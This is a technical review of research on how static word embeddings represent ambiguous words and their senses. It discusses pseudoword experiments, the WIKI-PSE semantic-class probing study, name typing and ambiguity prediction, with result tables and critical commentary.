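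The other test used words that differ only in how their neighbours combine. Five words occurred with *a* on one side and *b* on the other, in either order. Five more occurred in these contexts and also between two *a*'s or two *b*'s. In both groups, *a* and *b* are equally common on the left and equally common on the right. The SVM had to identify the second group. It got all four test words right with four of the embedding methods, but with PPMI and CBOW vectors it labelled all four negative, which was right for only two, though four words are too few to rule out luck. The researchers attribute skip-gram's success to updating the vectors one context at a time. That explanation is uncertain, because skip-gram's objective depends only on how often pairs of words occur together, and those frequencies are the same for both groups.

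### Gender as a small part of a vector

The artificial language with masculine and feminine words, used earlier to illustrate the limits of nearest neighbours, shows that a classifier can recover a property that accounts for little of a word's vector. The language has five nouns and five adjectives of each gender. In each sentence, the word on the left shows whether the middle word is a noun or an adjective. The word on the right is a gender marker half of the time, and otherwise one of five markers for the middle word's inflection pattern. Only one neighbour in four therefore carries information about gender, but the SVMs made no errors in any of ten trials, each with a new corpus of 100,000 sentences.

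Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze also tried to recover gender by analogy, the method by which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". They subtracted the vector of a feminine noun from that of a masculine noun and added that of a feminine adjective. The nearest word should then be a masculine adjective. Analogy failed in 16 percent of cases with PPMI vectors and 14 percent with LBL vectors, while nearest neighbours failed in 29 and 25 percent. Subtracting one noun from another removes what nouns have in common, which may be why analogy did better. But the two nouns can also differ in inflection pattern, and that difference remains. Analogy works cleanly only if the words differ in a single respect, and real words seldom do. In the researchers' example, London is to England as Ankara is to Turkey for political capitals but not for cultural ones, since Turkey's cultural capital is Istanbul.

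Gender was easier to detect than a rare sense because each word in the artificial language has only one gender, so none of its occurrences are evidence for the other. The gender signal was small, but nothing counteracted it, whereas the food sense of "apple" counteracts its company sense in any probe that separates foods from companies.

### Merging real words to test the weighted sum

Arora and colleagues used pseudowords made from real text to check Theorem 2 itself, without a probe. They trained vectors on Wikipedia, chose pairs of words at random and replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a single token. They then trained vectors for the new tokens and kept all other vectors fixed. For each pseudoword, Theorem 2 predicts a vector, namely the average of the two original vectors weighted by their frequencies. The researchers compared it with the trained vector in two ways.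 One was the cosine between the two vectors, and the other was the relative error, the squared distance between them divided by the squared length of the predicted vector. They ran the test with GloVe and with SN, an embedding method of their own, and averaged over five runs:

| Merged pairs | GloVe, cosine | GloVe, relative error | SN, cosine | SN, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
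| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With 30,000 pairs, about 90 percent of the vocabulary consists of pseudowords. Arora and colleagues note that most neighbours of any pseudoword are then pseudowords too, so the original vectors are no longer good sense vectors. This may explain the drop for GloVe, but it explains less well why SN had already fallen to 0.72 with 1,000 pairs. In a variant with word2vec, which includes skip-gram and CBOW, the researchers retrained all the vectors from scratch and aligned the old and new spaces with a linear map. The cosines lay between 0.86 and 0.92.

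A cosine of 0.91 is high for vectors with 300 coordinates, but it's weak evidence for the exact weights. Suppose one word of a pair is ten times as frequent as the other and their vectors are perpendicular and equal in length. Under the logarithmic weights of the 2016 preprint, the pseudoword's vector would be the common word's vector plus 0.5 times the rare word's. The prediction from Theorem 2, with weights of 0.91 and 0.09, would still have a cosine of 0.93 with that vector, and the common word's vector alone would reach 0.89. Words in a random pair often differ greatly in frequency, and for such pairs the test hardly distinguishes the two formulas or shows whether the rare word is represented at all.

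The relative errors are more informative than the cosines because they also depend on vector length. If the trained and predicted vectors had the same length, an average cosine of 0.91 would mean an average error of 0.18. The measured error for ten GloVe pairs is 0.29, so at least some of the predicted vectors had the wrong length. Weights that add up to more than one, as in the 2016 formula, would produce this discrepancy, but so would predicted vectors that were too short.

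An experiment with a different purpose fits the proportional weights better. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, inserted pseudowords into 482 million words of Wikipedia text and trained CBOW vectors with 100 coordinates. Some pseudowords had the same frequency but different amounts of noise, the proportion of their occurrences scattered at random through the corpus. Such a pseudoword resembles an ambiguous word with one real sense and one meaningless sense. As the noise increased, its vector moved smoothly from the original word's vector to a short vector perpendicular to it, and its length shrank roughly linearly. Theorem 2 implies roughly this, because the real sense's weight falls in proportion to its share. Logarithmic weights would have kept the length nearly constant until noise made up about half the occurrences. The comparison is loose because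 the preprint assumes that the two senses have no neighbours in common, whereas random occurrences share neighbours with every word.

Wilson and Schakel also replaced each occurrence of a word, such as "squad", at random with one of several tokens, each about half as frequent as the one before. All the tokens appeared in the same kinds of contexts, but the directions of their vectors changed gradually with frequency. A pseudoword is always more frequent than either of its components, so in any pseudoword test, part of the gap between the predicted and trained vectors could be due to frequency alone.

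The second test by Arora and colleagues used real ambiguous words. Labelling every occurrence of many words would have been too laborious, so they used WordNet's definitions and example sentences for each sense. They first estimated the matrix $A$ of Theorem 1, which converts a word's average context into its vector. When they fitted $A$ on two thirds of the words and applied it to the rest, the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 to 0.96. Without $A$, the cosine between average contexts and word vectors was about 0.58. They then used $A$ to turn the WordNet text for each sense into an approximate sense vector. If a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors, it must lie in their span, the set of all their weighted sums. For the ambiguous words in a 2010 competition on word senses, the average cosine between the word's vector and the span was 0.72 with GloVe,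 0.73 with skip-gram and 0.76 with SN.

By comparison, the cosine between a random vector in 300 dimensions and the span of three others is typically about $\sqrt{3/300}=0.1$. But many real word vectors share a common direction, so the span of another word's senses would be a fairer baseline. The test also allows any weights, even negative ones, so although it supports the idea that the senses add up to the word's vector, it cannot show how much each sense contributes.

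### How artificial words differ from real ones

All five ambiguous words in the 2016 language have the same two senses. All *c–d* words also occur with the same ten words on each side, so their contexts don't distinguish them. Real food words such as "bread" and "wine" have partly different neighbours, so a food class is more scattered than the *c–d* class, and a small food component in "apple" is harder to tell apart from that scatter. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) describes an artificial language for studying language models that is richer in this respect, with 60 word forms and four classes. The words that can follow depend on the form, the class and the particular combination of the two, so "walk" as a verb can have properties that neither "walk" nor verbs in general have. The researchers can strengthen or remove the effect of the combination.

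Random pairs of real words bring back the variety but usually combine unrelated meanings, so they resemble homonyms such as "bat" much more than polysemous words such as "lamb". Evidence from word sense disambiguation suggests that this makes them too easy. Pilehvar and Navigli ran the same disambiguation program on 20 real ambiguous nouns and on pseudowords with the same numbers of senses and the same sense frequencies. It chose the right sense 73.3 percent of the time for the real nouns and 78.8 percent for random pseudowords. They also built pseudowords to imitate particular nouns by finding, for each sense in WordNet, a related word with only one meaning. "Deficiency", for instance, can be modelled by merging "lack" and "shortfall". The program scored 75.1 percent on these, much closer to its score on the real nouns. Random pairs were also easiest when Nakov and Hearst tested a classifier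 on medical abstracts. With a wide context window, it reached 81.9 percent on random pairs, 78.0 percent on real ambiguous abbreviations, and 75.3 percent on pairs drawn from categories that real ambiguous words combine.

These figures come from programs that use the surrounding sentence, so they don't transfer directly to probes. Related senses are hard to tell apart in context because their contexts are similar. This similarity can help a probe that detects one sense in the word's vector, because the other sense pulls less strongly in the opposite direction. It can also hurt, because words that have only the related sense lie closer to the boundary and may become false positives. Which effect is larger depends on the classes, and neither the random pairs nor the five-word test can show which.

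Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, measured how far artificial ambiguity can depart from the natural kind. From each of two corpora, one of cooking recipes and one of children's stories, they deliberately chose the 50 most dissimilar pairs of reasonably frequent words. They merged each pair into a pseudoword and then trained small language models on the altered text. In a word2vec space, they took each word's 20 nearest neighbours and computed the average distance, which is larger when the neighbours are spread over several regions:

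| Type of word | Recipes | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| One sense | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Polysemous | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Homonyms | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Pseudowords from dissimilar pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |

In the recipes, these pseudowords differ more from homonyms than homonyms do from words with one sense. Random pairs should be less extreme than pairs chosen for dissimilarity, but the measurements show that the neighbours of merged words can be more spread out, on average, than those of natural homonyms.

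Regneri and colleagues also made versions of the corpora in which they replaced only half the occurrences of each component word. The other half stayed in the text as synonyms of the pseudoword, just as "club" is a synonym of "bat". In the usual design, which Arora and colleagues followed, the pseudoword replaces every occurrence of both words, so a probe for the "river" sense of "airplane-river" would have to learn from words such as "stream" and "lake". If half the occurrences remain, "river" itself could be a training word, with a vector learned from the same corpus as the pseudoword's.

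## Probing for senses in Wikipedia text labelled by meaning

Pseudowords have exact sense frequencies, but they usually combine meanings that no real word combines. To test probes on natural ambiguous words, researchers need text that is labelled with the sense of each occurrence and long enough to train an embedding. SemCor has sense labels, but its 235,000 are too few. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues took their labels from Wikipedia, where editors link many nouns and names to the articles about their referents. The link on "apple", for example, shows whether the writer meant the fruit or the company.

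### From links to semantic classes

The resulting dataset, WIKI-PSE, is built from the English Wikipedia of 7 July 2014. For each link, the researchers looked up the target article in Freebase, a public database of people, places and things, and translated its Freebase category into FIGER, a system of 113 entity types that Ling and Weld published in 2012. For example, in a sentence about mixing a tart juice with sweeter ones, "apple" links to the fruit and gets the class food. In two other sentences, about a rumoured smartwatch and an app for iOS devices, it links to the company and gets the class organization. "Apple" therefore belongs to both classes, and the organization sense has a dominance of two thirds in these three sentences.

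Many FIGER types have subtypes, such as author and politician under person. Freebase lists Karl Marx as both, so automatic labelling would mark every mention of him as both, although a sentence may concern only one of these roles. The researchers therefore kept only the top-level classes, 34 of which occur in the data. These range from the most frequent, location, person and organization, down to biology and colour. At this level a mention rarely has two classes, though some labelling errors remain.

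Wikipedia editors link only some mentions of a word, so the researchers put an @ sign on each side of every linked mention. This makes "@apple@" and the unlinked "apple" different words with different vectors. Every occurrence used to train the vector for "@apple@" therefore has a label, and the researchers know the exact share of each sense. They treated a linked phrase, such as a person's full name, as one word.

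The researchers kept only sentences with at least one link, which left about 550 million words of text. More than 17 million of these words are labelled, about 70 times as many as in SemCor. Lowercasing the text and dropping words that occurred fewer than 20 times gave a vocabulary of about 500,000 words. About 276,000 of them have labels, averaging 1.24 classes each.

Most labelled words have only one class, so a random sample would contain few ambiguous words. The researchers took all the words with several classes, about one labelled word in six, and added an equal number of randomly chosen words with one class. They split each group randomly in half to make a training set and a test set of 44,250 words each, half of them ambiguous. The ambiguous words have about 2.5 classes on average. These probes also train on ambiguous words, unlike the classifiers in the artificial language, which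 learned from unambiguous middle words. By the earlier argument, this should shift their decision boundaries so that they detect more of the rarer senses.

Much of the ambiguity in WIKI-PSE comes from things that share a name. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, give the example of "Roberta", which can mean a musical, a town or the game designer Roberta Williams. "Larch" can mean a tree or a programming language. Such cases are more like homonyms than like "lamb". The dataset covers only nouns and names, so it provides no evidence about the senses of verbs.

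### Three vectors for each word

The researchers trained one yes-or-no probe for each of the 34 classes and ran all of them on every held-out word. They used logistic regression, a neural network with one hidden layer, and nearest neighbours as classifiers. They trained the word vectors with skip-gram and structured skip-gram at 100, 200, 300 and 400 dimensions, using a window of five words and ten negative samples for each real context word.

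The first kind of vector is the ordinary word vector, trained on all occurrences of "@apple@" together. The other two kinds are sums of sense vectors. The researchers replaced each labelled mention with a token that names its class, such as "@apple@-food" or "@apple@-organization", so that training produces one vector for each class of a word. The uniform sum gives every sense vector a weight of 1 and is common in work on embeddings with several vectors per word. The weighted sum weights each sense vector by that sense's share of the word's occurrences, which gives the vector that Theorem 2 of Arora and colleagues predicts for the word.

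All three vectors have the same number of coordinates, which makes the comparison informative. If probes recover rare senses from the uniform sum, a single vector can encode them. If probes recover more rare senses from the uniform sum than from the ordinary word vector, ordinary training hides those senses, rather than the limit of one vector per word. If Theorem 2 holds exactly, probes should do equally well on the weighted sum and the word vector.

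For a word with one class, both sums reduce to a single sense vector trained on the same occurrences as the word vector. Differences between the three representations should therefore come almost entirely from the ambiguous half of the test set, which contains about 72 percent of the correct labels because its words have more classes.

The uniform sum is a benchmark, not a practical embedding method. To build it for a held-out word, the researchers had to use that word's own labels to separate its occurrences by class, then add one vector per class. Building the same vector from unlabelled text would require first working out the sense of each mention.

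### What the probes recovered

The researchers scored the probes with micro F1, which pools the decisions of all 34 classifiers and computes one F1 score from the total. With 44,250 test words there are about 1.5 million decisions, and the right answer is yes in only 5 percent of them, so accuracy would be useless here. With 300-dimensional vectors the scores were:

| Embedding and vector | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
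|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram, uniform sum | 0.800 | 0.765 | 0.832 |
| Skip-gram, word vector | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.787 |
| Skip-gram, weighted sum | 0.699 | 0.728 | 0.752 |
| Structured skip-gram, uniform sum | 0.812 | 0.755 | 0.842 |
| Structured skip-gram, word vector | 0.760 | 0.741 | 0.797 |
| Structured skip-gram, weighted sum | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.767 |

In every column, the uniform sum comes first, the word vector second and the weighted sum third. The same order holds at the other three vector sizes, making 24 comparisons in all. The nearest-neighbour gap between the word vector and the weighted sum is sometimes very small, only 0.002 for skip-gram at this size, but the word vector always ranks higher.

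Random guessing that assigns each class with a probability equal to its share of the training words scores 0.273. Zhao and colleagues later got a similar score, 0.267, when they trained the neural probe on random vectors. They also repeated the main test with their own neural probe and got the same score for skip-gram word vectors, 0.787.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. A rule that ignored the vector and labelled every word as a person, a location and an organization would score about 0.46 on the class counts that Zhao and colleagues list. The word vectors still score far above this, so they clearly hold information about classes.

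That rule scores high because the classes are so uneven. Person, location, organization and art account for 74 percent of the labels in the test set, while the 23 smallest classes, including food, disease, law and colour, together account for 5 percent. Food has 480 of the 77,706 labels, so if the food probe had missed all of them, overall recall would have fallen by only 0.006. The headline scores are therefore good evidence of how well the probes handle names that a person shares with a place, but almost no evidence of whether a probe can find the fruit sense of "apple".

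The neural network beat logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.05 in the table. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded that flat boundaries cannot fully separate the classes and that researchers should use non-linear probes. Others dispute whether a stronger probe shows more about the vector or learns more from its training labels. The linear probe ranked the three vectors in the same order, so the ranking does not depend on this dispute.

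### More dimensions, different neighbours

Longer vectors improved the trained probes only slightly, which is weak evidence that a word's senses are hard to recover because they crowd one another in too few dimensions. With skip-gram word vectors, the neural probe's score rose from 0.773 at 100 dimensions to 0.786 at 200 and then stayed level, while logistic regression improved steadily from 0.723 at 100 to 0.747 at 400. Changing the weights of the senses mattered more. With the neural probe, the uniform sum in 100 dimensions scored 0.830, compared with 0.786 for the word vector in 400.

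Nearest-neighbour performance fell as the vectors grew, from 0.738 at 100 dimensions to 0.727 at 400. To find out why, the researchers counted the different classes among the five words closest to each word, and found 1.42 times as many at 400 dimensions as at 200. They suggest that larger vectors have room to encode peculiarities of individual words, which then affect the cosine as much as the general class does. Cosine similarity uses the full vector, whereas a trained probe can ignore the coordinates that encode these peculiarities.

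Common embedding benchmarks would have hidden this. On MEN, a list of word pairs that people rated for relatedness, the correlation between skip-gram similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.633 at 100 dimensions to 0.708 at 400. At 300 dimensions, skip-gram also beat structured skip-gram on MEN, 0.695 to 0.645, although structured skip-gram did better in all the probing tests with word vectors. The researchers argue that similarity benchmarks mostly test a word's majority sense. If so, an embedding can improve on them without representing minor senses any better.

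For words with two classes, they also counted the different classes among the five nearest words. This number rose as the less common class gained a larger share, and it was highest when the two classes were almost equally frequent. When one class dominated, most of the neighbours shared it. This is what one would expect from the weighted-average theory, since an equal mixture lies about halfway between two clusters.

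### Embeddings trained on more text

Public embeddings are trained on far more text than WIKI-PSE contains, which might give rare senses enough examples. The researchers tested GloVe vectors trained on 6 billion words of Wikipedia and news, about eleven times the size of their own corpus, and fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia. They could compare only single words that appear in both vocabularies, which left 13,000 for training and 13,000 for testing. These words have 2.67 classes on average, compared with 1.75 in the full dataset.

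| 300-dimensional vector | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured skip-gram, uniform sum | 0.766 | 0.709 | 0.767 |
| Structured skip-gram, word vector | 0.711 | 0.605 | 0.715 |
| fastText | 0.699 | 0.599 | 0.697 |
| GloVe | 0.667 | 0.638 | 0.685 |
| Structured skip-gram, weighted sum | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.667 |

All the scores are lower than on the full dataset, which the researchers attribute to the smaller training set and the larger number of classes per word. The larger corpora gave no advantage with trained probes. This would be expected if a sense's share of a word's occurrences matters more than the number of times it occurs, because eleven times as much text of the same kind leaves the shares unchanged.

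The comparison favours the researchers' own vectors, though, because their labels describe exactly the occurrences on which they trained "@apple@". The public vector for "apple" also reflects unlinked mentions and, for GloVe, news articles, where the fruit and the company may occur in different proportions. Part of the gap could therefore come from a mismatch between the labels and the training text rather than from a weakness in GloVe or fastText.

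The neural probe's advantage nearly disappeared with 13,000 training words instead of 44,250. It beat logistic regression by 0.004 on the word vectors and by 0.001 on the uniform sums. The probe may have needed many labelled words to learn the curved boundaries it found on the full dataset, but the two sets of words also differ in other ways, such as the smaller one excluding multi-word names.

Zhao and colleagues built a single vector per word by running BERT, a contextual model, over labelled sentences and averaging its vectors for the word's occurrences. The averages from BERT's upper layers scored about 0.81, against 0.787 for skip-gram. To save computing time, they sampled at most 100 contexts for each combination of word and class. If they averaged over that sample, frequent senses counted for less than they do in ordinary text, and the average was closer to a uniform sum of the senses.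 Part of the improvement may therefore come from the weighting rather than from BERT.

### Which senses the probes miss

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues broke down the results of the neural probe on 400-dimensional structured skip-gram vectors to show which senses are hard to find. They report only recall, because a false positive is a class that the word never has in the corpus and therefore has no dominance or frequency to group it by.

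The clearest factor in recall is dominance, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given sense. With ordinary word vectors, recall falls sharply once that share is below about 30 percent, and with the weighted sum it does so below about 40 percent. With the uniform sum, the probes still find about 90 percent of senses with a 30 percent share, and recall drops less steeply below that. Results were better in the artificial language, whose ambiguous words were all alike, and skip-gram vectors there still revealed a sense with a 25 percent share.

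A limit of about 30 percent excludes many real senses, since the typical second sense has a share of only 8 percent, according to a 1999 estimate that Nakov and Hearst cite. That estimate is for ordinary words, not Wikipedia names, but it suggests that success with words whose senses are fairly balanced does not carry over to most minor senses.

Contextual models can show a similar dependence on frequency. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) tested "may" and "must", each of which has a root sense (permission or obligation) and an epistemic sense (how likely something is). "You must leave" normally has the root sense, and "you must be tired" the epistemic one. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 99 percent on each word's more common sense, but only 26 percent on root "may" and 8 percent on epistemic "must". The link with frequency appeared only when the surrounding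 context was uninformative, and a static vector has no surrounding context to draw on.

Recall also depends on the absolute number of times a sense occurs with the word. All three kinds of vector gave high recall for senses that occur more than about 20 times with the word. *Analyzing ambiguity and word embeddings by probing semantic classes*, a Microsoft Research summary for general readers, reports recall of more than 80 percent for word vectors on these senses. For rarer senses, the uniform sum did clearly better than the other two.

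Frequency and dominance are hard to separate in these results. A sense with 10 occurrences in a word that occurs 200 times is rare by both measures, and the researchers plotted one factor at a time. Averages over frequency can also hide the effect of dominance, because many of the senses with more than 20 occurrences are the dominant or only sense of their word, which makes them easy to find. To separate the two factors, one could compare senses that each occur, say, 50 times, some in words where they are the majority sense and others in words where they are a small minority. Results from the artificial language suggest that the minority senses would be much harder to find.

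Recall was also lower for words with more classes. For words with more than three classes, it stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 with word vectors and was about 0.1 lower with weighted sums. The decline was smaller with uniform sums. Part of the decline probably reflects dominance again, because a word with five classes has at least one class, and usually several, with a share of 20 percent or less. If crowding in the vector were the main problem, recall should also have dropped sharply when five sense vectors were added with equal coefficients. It dropped somewhat, so interference may also lower recall, but less than the weights do.

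The last factor is typicality, which measures how well a class fits the word's other classes. The researchers computed the correlation between each pair of classes across the training words. The correlation is positive if words that have one class tend to have the other. The typicality of a class for a word is its average correlation with the word's other classes. If words for animals often also name foods, as "lamb" does, food has a higher typicality for an animal word than for a company name.

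Probes found typical classes more easily. The main exception was the classes with negative typicality, which did relatively well because they are often very frequent classes such as person and location. The general pattern agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a food probe could detect a weaker food sense when the word's other sense was an animal than when it was a company. But the probes may be relying on associations between classes instead of detecting each sense. If many training words are both animals and foods, the food probe can learn to treat any animal context as a sign of food. It would then label "lamb" as food without detecting its food sense, and it would also label some animals that nobody eats as food. Recall isn't affected by these false positives, so it can't distinguish the two explanations.

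### How much weight training gives a rare sense

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues draw two conclusions from the ranking of the three vectors. First, a single vector can represent several senses well, including rare ones, since the uniform sum does so with the same number of coordinates. Second, ordinary training weights senses somewhere between equally and in proportion to their frequency. A rare sense gets more weight than its share of occurrences, but too little for the probes to find it reliably.

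The points at which recall starts to fall allow a rough estimate of that weight, if we assume that a probe begins to miss a sense when its weight drops below some fixed fraction of the weight of the word's other sense, and that this fraction is the same for weighted sums and word vectors. For weighted sums, recall begins to fall sharply at a share of about 0.4, where the ratio of the two weights is 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. For word vectors, it begins to fall sharply at about 0.3, so training would have to give a sense with that share about 0.67 times the weight of the other one. The ratio at that share would be 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43, under the proportional weights of Theorem 2, and about 0.82 under the logarithmic weights that Arora and colleagues fitted to merged words in 2016.

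The estimate of 0.67 lies between the predictions of the two formulas. It is crude, because the researchers grouped shares in steps of 0.1 and trained a separate probe for each kind of vector. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because word vectors did better than weighted sums in all 24 comparisons. That would be unlikely if training gave each sense exactly the weight that Theorem 2 predicts. The logarithmic weights were also imprecise. Across the artificial words that Arora and colleagues made by merging pairs of words, the correlation between the rare word's weight and the logarithm of the frequency ratio was only 0.67, so the weight varied a good deal between pairs with the same ratio.

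Skip-gram training moves a word's vector further when the vector predicts a neighbouring word badly, which may give a rare sense extra weight. Once the vector of "apple" points towards the company's contexts, it predicts "iOS" and "smartwatch" well but "juice" and "pie" badly, so each sentence about the fruit moves it more than a sentence about the company does. Nobody has tested this explanation on WIKI-PSE, and Theorem 2 does not account for this effect because it uses averages of contexts in which every occurrence counts equally.

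Senses with equal coefficients can still differ in influence because their vectors differ in length. Zhou and Bollegala (2022), in *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings*, extended an earlier result for word vectors to derive that the squared length of a sense vector should grow with the logarithm of the sense's frequency. They trained sense vectors on SemCor and found a moderate correlation between squared length and log frequency, 0.437 for GloVe and 0.440 for skip-gram. The link was much stronger within a single word. With skip-gram, choosing the sense with the longest vector identified the most frequent sense for 95.6 percent of ambiguous words, compared with 67.6 percent for a random choice. The link was weaker for words that are rare in SemCor.

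If frequent senses also have longer vectors in WIKI-PSE, a uniform sum still favours them. Suppose the organization vector of "apple" is 1.5 times as long as the food vector. With equal coefficients, the food vector then contributes 40 percent of the two vectors' combined length instead of half. This could help explain why recall falls for rare senses even with the uniform sum. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues attribute that drop to factors such as low frequency. The uniform sum may also understate what a single vector can hold. To check, researchers could scale all the sense vectors to the same length before adding them and rerun the probes.

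They could also measure the weights without a probe. WIKI-PSE can be used to train both the vector of "@apple@" and its two sense vectors, so they could find the coefficients that best reproduce the word vector from the sense vectors. The two training runs place words in different spaces, but unlabelled words occur in both and can be used to align the spaces with a linear map, as Arora and colleagues did for their merged words. Repeating this for the 44,250 ambiguous words would show directly how a sense's weight depends on its share.

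Giving rare senses more weight in a word vector necessarily gives the dominant sense relatively less, and it does not always improve the vector. In the study's tests on practical language tasks, the uniform sum did no better than the ordinary word vector and sometimes did worse.

### Names with several types

Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating Word Embeddings in Multi-label Classification Using Fine-grained Name Typing*, studied the same question with a database instead of a labelled text. They trained probes to list every type of thing that a name can refer to. For "Washington", a complete list has to include the types of the city, the state and George Washington, who was a person, a politician and a soldier.

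For each name, the researchers collected all the Freebase entities that carry it and combined their types, using the 50 most frequent FIGER types. Here they kept subtypes such as city, actor and airline. From the single-word names that occur at least 100 times in Wikipedia, they drew 100,000 at random and used 50,000 for training, 20,000 for development and 30,000 for testing. A name has about 3.8 types on average. They trained one yes-or-no probe per type, as in the later study, and compared four embeddings that they had trained on Wikipedia with a window of three words. The table gives micro F1 and the share of names for which all 50 answers were correct, both in percent:

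| Embedding | Logistic regression, F1 | Logistic regression, all correct | Neural network, F1 | Neural network, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 47.8 | 19.2 | 54.6 | 24.9 |
| Skip-gram | 49.3 | 22.6 | 53.5 | 25.2 |
| CWindow | 49.8 | 22.6 | 54.2 | 25.1 |
| Structured skip-gram | 50.5 | 23.4 | 53.6 | 25.2 |

The neural probe did better than the linear one with every embedding, but it got the full list of types right for only a quarter of the names. The choice of embedding hardly mattered with the neural probe, but with the linear probe, the two embeddings that use word order beat their counterparts that ignore it. In WIKI-PSE, by contrast, structured skip-gram beat skip-gram with both kinds of trained probe.

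Differences between the tasks help explain why the F1 of about 0.54 is so far below the later study's 0.787. Telling actors from directors is harder than telling persons from places. The labels behind the lower score also come from the Freebase database, not from the text. Freebase lists "Falcon" as an animal, an aircraft, a piece of software and a work of art, even if Wikipedia never uses the bare word for some of them. A probe that misses the software sense may therefore be missing a sense that never appeared in the training text. In WIKI-PSE, every class of a word occurs at least once in the corpus, so a miss is better evidence that the vector doesn't encode that class.

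Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues expected names with a single type to be the easiest, but the probes did best on names with two types. They suspect that Freebase lists only one type for some names that have several, so a probe that finds an unlisted type loses points for a correct answer. The score fell for names with three types, as they expected, but rose again from four types upwards. They hypothesize that names with many types have better vectors because they appear more often in the corpus.

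Some of the rise may come from the measure itself, because a positive prediction is more likely to be right by chance when a name has more true types. A probe that picked types at random would have a precision of 4 percent on names with two types and 20 percent on names with ten. The fall in recall with the number of classes in WIKI-PSE is therefore consistent with the eventual rise in F1 on the names. Checking the researchers' hypothesis would require the share of each name's mentions that carry each type. WIKI-PSE records these shares for its words, but a database of names doesn't include them.

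## Predicting whether a word has more than one sense

A probe that only predicts whether a word has one sense or several can be right about "apple" without detecting its fruit sense. Its success is therefore only indirect evidence that the embedding encodes any particular sense, unlike the success of a probe that must list every type of thing a name such as "Washington" refers to.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained such a probe on WIKI-PSE, using the same training and test words as for the semantic classes. Half of these words are ambiguous, so guessing is right half the time. The researchers used 400-dimensional structured skip-gram vectors and scaled them all to the same length. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on a single number, the word's frequency. The tendency of frequent words to have more senses, which Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar trace to the linguist George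 Zipf, makes this baseline a serious competitor. In WIKI-PSE, a frequent word also has more chances to pick up a second label, including a wrong one. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Input | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 64.8 | – | – |
| Word vector | 77.9 | 72.1 | 81.2 |
| Weighted sum | 76.9 | 69.2 | 81.1 |
| Uniform sum | 96.2 | 72.2 | 97.1 |

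With word vectors, the neural probe made about 8,300 mistakes on the test words, while the frequency baseline made about 15,600. The probe's accuracy rose with the number of classes and was close to 100 percent for words with six or more. But such words are uncommon, so the overall score depends mainly on words with two or three classes.

The researchers repeated the test on another version of Wikipedia, in which each noun is labelled with one of 26 supersenses, WordNet's broad categories such as artifact or communication. They used 200-dimensional vectors that Flekova and Gurevych had published in 2016. The neural probe reached 73.0 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for frequency alone and 65.4 percent for nearest neighbours. The neural probe again beat the frequency baseline, but it removed only about a sixth of the baseline's errors, compared with nearly half in WIKI-PSE.

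### Counting senses without identifying them

The nearest-neighbour classifier did worse than the trained probes, so words with similar degrees of ambiguity do not seem to lie close together. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggest that the trained probes approximate checking for each semantic class and then counting the classes found. They point out that this works only if each class is recognisable, and rare senses in ordinary word vectors are not.

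Logistic regression has no separate counting step, but an invented example shows how it could come close. Suppose that all sense vectors have length 1, that those of different classes are at right angles, and that the probe gives each of them a score of 1. If a word's senses have shares $a_1, a_2,\dots$ and the researcher scales the weighted sum to length 1, its score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

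A word with one sense scores 1, a word split equally between two senses scores 1.41, and one split equally among six scores 2.45. With a cut-off at 1.2, the probe classifies every word with several balanced senses as ambiguous, but it classifies a word split 90 to 10, which scores 1.10, as unambiguous. In this example, the less common of two senses needs a share of about 0.19 for the probe to classify the word as ambiguous. The example matches the rise in accuracy with the number of classes, although real sense vectors are neither equally long nor at right angles.

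The uniform sum removes the difficulty with lopsided words, because it gives every two-class word the score of an equal mixture. This could explain the 97.1 percent, but it also makes that figure hard to interpret. A uniform sum contains one vector for each of a word's classes, so a probe could identify words with several classes by detecting that their vectors are sums, without any information about what the summed vectors mean. Scaling the vectors to the same length removes the most obvious trace of addition, but a sum can still differ in direction, as the example shows.

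Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding the vectors of two unrelated words from the same class, such as two people. A probe that counts classes should classify the sum as "one", while a probe that detects addition should often classify it as "several". Nobody has reported this test, so it is unclear how much of the 97.1 percent reflects meaning. This problem does not affect the 81.2 percent result, because ordinary training does not use the labels.

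### Surnames and full names

The probe's most confident predictions suggest another explanation for the 81.2 percent. The ten words it rated most likely to be ambiguous were "liberty", "aurora", "arcadia", "brown", "marshall", "green", "howard", "lucas", "smith" and "taylor". Most of them are surnames, and several also name places or colours. "Green" has ten classes in the data, including food, religion and a transit line. Of the ten words it rated most likely to be unambiguous, eight were full personal names, such as "Patrick Rafter" and "Nasser Hussain". The other two were "Calliostomatidae", a family of sea snails, and "Old World".

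WIKI-PSE treats a linked phrase as one word. Nine of the ten unambiguous entries are two-word phrases, while all ten ambiguous entries are single words. A full name usually refers to one person, whereas a surname can refer to many people and to towns and companies named after them. A probe that had only learned to tell surnames from full names would therefore often predict ambiguity correctly. Because it would be relying on a general fact about names, its prediction for "Taylor" would not show that the vector of "Taylor" contains several senses.

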